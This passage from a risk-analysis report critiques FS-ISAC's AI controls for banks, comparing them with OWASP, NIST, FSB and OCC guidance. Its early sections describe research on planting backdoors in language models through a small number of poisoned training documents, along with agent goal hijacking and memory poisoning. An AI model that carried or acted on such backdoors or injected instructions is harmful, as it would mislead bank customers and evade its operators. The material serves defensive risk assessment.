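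One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

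The experiment removes one reason for confidence, the idea that a huge dataset dilutes the poison, but it does not show that a bank's chatbot is likely to contain a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Making a model produce gibberish is also much simpler than making it approve a fraudulent loan. Still, for outside models, "unknown" would be a more accurate entry in a risk register than "low".

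Monitoring standard performance metrics, one of FS-ISAC's controls against poisoning, would probably miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Another of its controls, restricting access to the bank's own fine-tuning data, looks more useful, especially where outside contractors supply the examples.

### Model theft

FS-ISAC also rates model theft as low, because in early 2024 it knew of no public incident or research demonstrating the theft of an LLM. Its definition of theft includes querying a model and using the answers to build a copy. This overlaps with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another.

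The evidence has changed since then. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. CyberScoop lists six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The advisory also lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Just Security reports that Anthropic had already said in February that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

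These are accusations by one government and a competitor, and distillation copies a model's abilities without taking the model itself. Even so, the alleged acts fit FS-ISAC's definition, so its stated reason for the low rating no longer applies.

A "Low" rating may still be right for a bank's mortgage chatbot. Few people would go to much trouble to copy one, and if it runs on a rented model, the provider would bear most of the loss. A fraud-detection model deserves a higher rating because, as FS-ISAC notes, attackers may copy a model to design other attacks.

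FS-ISAC lists three controls for model theft, which cover access and the auditing of logs. None limits how many questions someone may ask. FS-ISAC recommends request limits in its entry on denial of service instead, to stop attackers from overloading a model. OWASP has since grouped the two problems. It dropped model theft as a separate category in 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and in its 2026 list it treats model cloning as a form of "unbounded consumption", for which it recommends quotas.

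### Agents and excessive agency

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a record or sending an email. It has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. FS-ISAC names this threat in the taxonomy but gives it no control table. The longer of the threat's two definitions repeats the text on model theft, apparently by mistake.

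Some controls relevant to agents are in other entries, so a team building an agent would have to collect them itself. In the entry on prompt injection, FS-ISAC recommends that a user approve each task before the model carries it out. It also rates insecure plug-ins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) as a high risk, and tells firms to test plug-ins, require authentication and avoid chaining them together.

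The gap matters more now. Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's LLM list, says agents moved "from experiments to real deployments" during 2025 (quoted in OWASP, 2025). In the list's 2026 edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the recommended controls as fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and fewer permissions. FS-ISAC's July 2026 advisory includes an action on limiting agents, but it fills only part of the gap.

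OWASP published a separate list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt that it had to go deeper. The first risk, in which malicious content changes an agent's goal, is close to FS-ISAC's indirect prompt injection. Several others go beyond the taxonomy:

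- Agents may reuse or leak access that they have inherited, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* puts it. An agent that works under an employee's login is an obvious case.
- Poison in an agent's memory can change its behaviour long after the original conversation.
- A false message between agents can misdirect a whole group of them, and one error can spread through automated processes.
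- A confident, polished explanation can persuade a person to approve a harmful action.

User approval, which FS-ISAC advises, protects less when an employee sees only the agent's summary, because the employee may then approve almost anything. The approval screen should take facts such as the payee and amount directly from the bank's own systems.

Suppose the bank now lets its mortgage chatbot correct an applicant's contact details and order a property valuation. The chatbot should have its own login, with permission for those two tasks in that applicant's file, and the permission should end when the application closes. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because an attacker may be able to override an instruction in the prompt. OWASP (2026) has since taken on a donated Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help firms enforce such limits while an agent is running.

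## Accidental failures, governance and the fit with NIST's framework

A mortgage chatbot with tightly limited permissions can still quote an applicant the wrong interest rate. The second half of FS-ISAC's controls paper covers failures like this, followed by new laws and world events. It gives mitigations for all of these risks except AI's environmental impact, where it only describes the energy use, carbon emissions and electronic waste.

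### Hallucination

A model's false answers can mislead staff and customers, and they can also help attackers. If a model recommends a software package that does not exist, a criminal can publish a malicious one under that name and wait for a developer to install it.

FS-ISAC lists three controls:

- Several models debate the answer until they reach a consensus.
- A second model checks the first one's facts. The example is NeMo Guardrails, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA.
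- The system searches the web to check statements in which the model had low confidence.

Consensus among models and review by a checking model are both weak on their own. Models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer. A checking model can make that mistake too, unless it has something reliable to check against.

None of the three controls involves a person, but in the taxonomy FS-ISAC does recommend human review and disclaimers for messages to customers, as well as software scans that can catch invented packages. It also advises comparing the model's answer with its source information. This comparison is probably the most useful control for a bank, because the correct mortgage rate is in the bank's own records and a web search may well return an old one.

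### The 14.5% result

To support web checks, FS-ISAC cites an experiment in which hallucinations by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. It credits the method to Cornell University, but the five researchers worked at Arizona State University and Tencent AI Lab. FS-ISAC probably made the mistake because Cornell's name appears at the top of the paper's page on arXiv, the public archive where the researchers posted it.

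Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, asked GPT-3.5 to write articles on 150 topics. They checked the first five sentences of each article against web searches, 750 sentences in all, and found almost half of them false or impossible to confirm. Their method adds four steps to the writing:

1. The model writes one sentence and picks out its key concepts, such as names, dates and places.
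2. The system looks up the probability that the model gave to each piece of a concept, and takes the lowest as the confidence score. An average would hide some doubts. A model that is unsure who the president is may hesitate over "Joe" but then be almost certain of "Biden".
3. For each doubtful concept, the model writes a yes-or-no question and answers it from web search results.
4. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites it from the search results. Only then does it write the next sentence.

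FS-ISAC also quotes the results for the separate parts, and these don't seem to fit the total. The method detected about 88% of hallucinations and repaired 57.6% of those. If nothing else changed, the remaining rate would be:

47.5% × (1 − 0.88 × 0.576) ≈ 23.4%

The 88% refers to single concepts. For whole sentences the figure was 86%, which would leave 24%, so the gap gets slightly wider.

The likely explanation is that the system in the combined test repaired each sentence before the model continued, whereas Varshney and colleagues had measured detection and repair on articles that GPT-3.5 wrote without correction. A sentence was more often false when an earlier one was false, so early repairs should prevent some later errors. If detection and repair worked as well as they had on the uncorrected articles, only about 29% of sentences can have been false when first written.

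That 29% is an inference, because the study does not report the rate before repair. The link between earlier and later errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that knows little about a topic will make mistakes throughout the article even if one error doesn't cause the next. Still, the combined result is hard to explain unless early corrections helped.

When the method checked every concept, it wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct sentences. FS-ISAC repeats the claim in the study's abstract that these false alarms introduce no new hallucinations, but the study's results show that about 3% of them did. Some repairs produced true but useless sentences. In an article about a Harry S. Kennedy, the system corrected a false claim about his presidency by changing the subject to John F. Kennedy. A bank's assistant would cause a new problem if it swapped one customer or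 fund for another in this way.

A bank should not expect the same improvement. The topics came mostly from long Wikipedia articles, so plenty of information about them was online. OpenAI had also withdrawn this version of GPT-3.5 a month before FS-ISAC's paper came out. Even after the improvement, 14.5% of sentences were wrong. The more lasting lesson is that outside evidence helps. GPT-3.5 caught 86% of its false sentences when it used web search, against 64% when it checked them from memory.

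Checking only low-confidence statements would miss some errors, because models sometimes assert a wrong fact with high confidence, as *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), found that most methods still check a model's output and don't diagnose the internal cause. It also found that retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a set of documents before it answers, makes answers more factual. This suits a bank if someone keeps the documents current. Ordinary software can insert figures such as rates and fees, so that the model supplies only the wording.

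### Bias and over-trust

FS-ISAC warns that a biased model could break fair-lending rules. It recommends training models on labelled data that leaves out characteristics often linked to bias, and trying to provoke biased output in tests before release.

A model can infer race or sex from other data, such as a postcode, even when those fields are left out. A bank also needs that information, or an estimate of it, to see whether approval rates differ between groups. Where the law allows, the bank should keep the data for testing without giving it to the model. It should also repeat the tests after release, because the mix of applicants changes, but FS-ISAC mentions only tests done before release.

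People also tend to treat chatbots as human, especially those with realistic voices. They may then reveal sensitive information, believe false answers or use the chatbot for jobs it can't do. FS-ISAC recommends training and testing the chatbot against the firm's communication standards, telling people they are talking to AI, refusing non-professional questions, and checking that replies are neutral in tone.

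Limiting the topics is probably the most effective of these, since it removes many of the conversations that could lead to attachment. Disclosure is necessary, but a customer who knows that the chatbot is software may still believe what it says. The tone check could even do harm, because customers easily accept a false answer given in a calm, professional voice. A link to the relevant clause of the mortgage agreement would give the customer a reason to check the answer.

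### Changing law and geopolitical disruption

FS-ISAC advises firms to prepare for changes in the law by working closely with regulators, so that new legislation takes account of firms' needs, and by aligning internal policy with ethical standards such as FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles. A large bank can work with regulators directly, while a small one will mostly depend on its trade association. An ethics policy may keep a firm ahead of some rules, but neither measure helps much when a new law forces the firm to give up an AI system. To prepare for that, the firm needs a list of its AI systems that records what each one does and what could replace it.

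FS-ISAC also warns that customers may object if a firm uses their conversations to fine-tune a model, but it gives no specific control for this. The firm should ask customers before training, since it can't reliably remove one customer's data from a model afterwards.

For geopolitical disruption, FS-ISAC recommends a disaster recovery plan that accounts for the location of resources, redundancy, and the use of data and components from trusted sources. These measures are sensible, but a firm can satisfy them on paper and still be vulnerable. Two chatbot products that run on the same company's model will both fail if that model becomes unavailable, and a trustworthy supplier can come under sanctions or lose access to chips. The mortgage team could keep its test questions and documents in a form that works with a second model, and test switching to it once a year.

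### NIST's four functions

The NIST AI RMF divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies across the other three. FS-ISAC's controls paper is not organised this way, so the sorting below is a matter of judgement, and some measures could go in more than one row.

| Function | What it involves | Measures in the controls paper | Coverage |
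|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, training, oversight of suppliers | Ethics policy, staff training, work with regulators | Partial |
| Map | The system's purpose and setting, who it affects, what could go wrong | Questions about third-party data, a decision on where deepfake detection would help most | Thin |
| Measure | Testing and tracking of risks | Bias and chatbot tests, penetration tests, stress tests of guardrails | Fair before release, thin afterwards |
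| Manage | Priorities, treatment, response and recovery | Hallucination checks, topic limits, access controls, recovery plan, disinformation exercise | Strongest |

Of the functions in NIST's framework, FS-ISAC's guidance covers mapping least, because it starts from threats. Under NIST's framework, an organisation first writes down what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. The mortgage team would have to decide whether the chatbot only explains documents or also influences lending decisions, and most of the later choices depend on the answer.

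Under "govern", NIST also includes an inventory of AI systems, clear lines of responsibility and safe retirement of old systems. The controls paper has none of these. Under "manage", NIST asks firms to decide whether a project should go ahead and to record the risks that remain after treatment. Neither NIST nor FS-ISAC sets an acceptable level of risk.

### What FS-ISAC took from NIST

The controls paper's only direct link to the framework is a footnote that credits NIST with a definition of prompt injection. The footnote's URL leads to the general web page for the NIST AI RMF, but the framework does not define prompt injection. Its short passage on security names other concerns, including data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. The quoted definition is almost identical to one in FS-ISAC's own taxonomy, so the footnote is not good evidence of what NIST recommends.

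Other papers in the series are closer to NIST's work. The Responsible AI Principles deal with accountability and fairness, and the vendor assessment deals with third-party risk, all of which the NIST AI RMF also covers. The taxonomy draws on a different NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which classifies attacks. FS-ISAC adopted some of its definitions, such as the distinction between poisoning that ruins a whole model and poisoning that changes its answers in a few chosen cases. FS-ISAC also added risks that can arise without an attacker, including hallucination.

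The taxonomy also has a table that sets FS-ISAC's work against the NIST AI RMF. It lists eight subjects on which FS-ISAC claims an advantage, but only the entry on privacy describes NIST's approach at all, calling it "academic". Four of the claims matter most to a risk officer:

- Hallucinations. The claim was fair in February 2024. NIST's framework covers accuracy and reliability in general terms but has no specific controls for false text from an LLM.
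- Privacy. FS-ISAC points to LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats in a system's design. That is more concrete than the NIST AI RMF, but NIST also has a separate Privacy Framework, which the table leaves out.
- Deepfakes. FS-ISAC claims "comprehensive defensive controls", which is an exaggeration for a list of two.
- Supply chain. FS-ISAC recommends a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. NIST covers supplier risk more broadly and with less technical detail.

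The comparison is also a little unfair, because NIST describes a process for any organisation and any kind of AI, while FS-ISAC lists particular threats and controls. A bank can use NIST's process to decide which systems need attention and FS-ISAC's lists to choose the controls.

NIST narrowed the gap in July 2024 with its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary companion to the framework. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include hallucination (which it calls "confabulation"), privacy, deceptive content, supply chains and over-reliance on humanlike systems. The profile also describes direct and indirect prompt injection, so it is a better source for that footnote.

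NIST updated its attack taxonomy in March 2025, and in December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. FS-ISAC had covered much the same topics across its own taxonomy, *Building AI into Cyber Defense* and the controls paper. Because the profile is still a preliminary draft, it is not yet a settled basis for an audit.

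### The sector framework and the FSB's practices

The financial sector's own voluntary framework, which Treasury released in February 2026, adapts the NIST AI RMF to financial firms. A firm answers a questionnaire to determine its stage of AI adoption, and that stage determines which of the 230 control objectives apply. The controls paper does not adjust its advice in this way, so a credit union with one pilot project gets the same advice as a bank with AI in every department. The framework is the better basis for a control programme, but FS-ISAC's documents remain useful for technical detail on particular attacks.

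The Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued a draft report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and the final report in October. The FSB's decisions are not binding. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not intend the draft to set an international standard or address the risks of frontier models, but it strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult it.

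The draft had 12 practices, the same number that DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) gives for the October report. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the draft's first four practices covered governance across the organisation and the next six covered risk over the life of an AI system. The governance practices give the board and senior management a central role. They also inform the decision on whether to adopt a technology and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The controls paper covers only what follows that decision and gives the board no role.

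The final report is also more specific about agents. The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The mortgage chatbot, for example, might correct a phone number automatically but would need an employee's approval to change the account that receives the loan.

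### The OCC's examiner framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* on 4 November 2026. The title is misleading, because the document also covers ordinary chatbots. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence.

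The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners. It creates no new expectations for banks and does not require them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should look at how AI changes existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, rather than treat it as a separate category.

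Banks have reason to read the November framework anyway, because it gives them some idea of what examiners may ask about generative AI and agents. Earlier in 2026, the OCC (2026) and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that leaves these systems out. American Banker's commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that removing the old framework was right but that the danger lay in not replacing it. It also noted that Congress's audit office had found the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule, despite being labeled guidance.

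The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. In its example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. FS-ISAC's taxonomy, by contrast, rates many threats by who hosts the model. By the OCC's test, the mortgage chatbot becomes riskier when it is allowed to change records, even if the model and host stay the same.

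Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) goes through the suggested controls, all of which the OCC phrases as things a bank "may" do. Several are missing from the controls paper:

- A written record of what a system is for, what it must not do, and which data and actions it may use.
- A choice between approval of each action by a person and live monitoring by someone who can step in.
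- Monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance.
- Tested arrangements for suspending a system and putting right the harm it has done.

Recovery would matter most if a bank's mortgage chatbot had quoted a wrong rate for a week. Someone would have to switch it off, find every applicant who saw the rate and decide what the bank owes them. FS-ISAC's recovery plan covers the loss of a system, but not one that keeps running and gives wrong answers.
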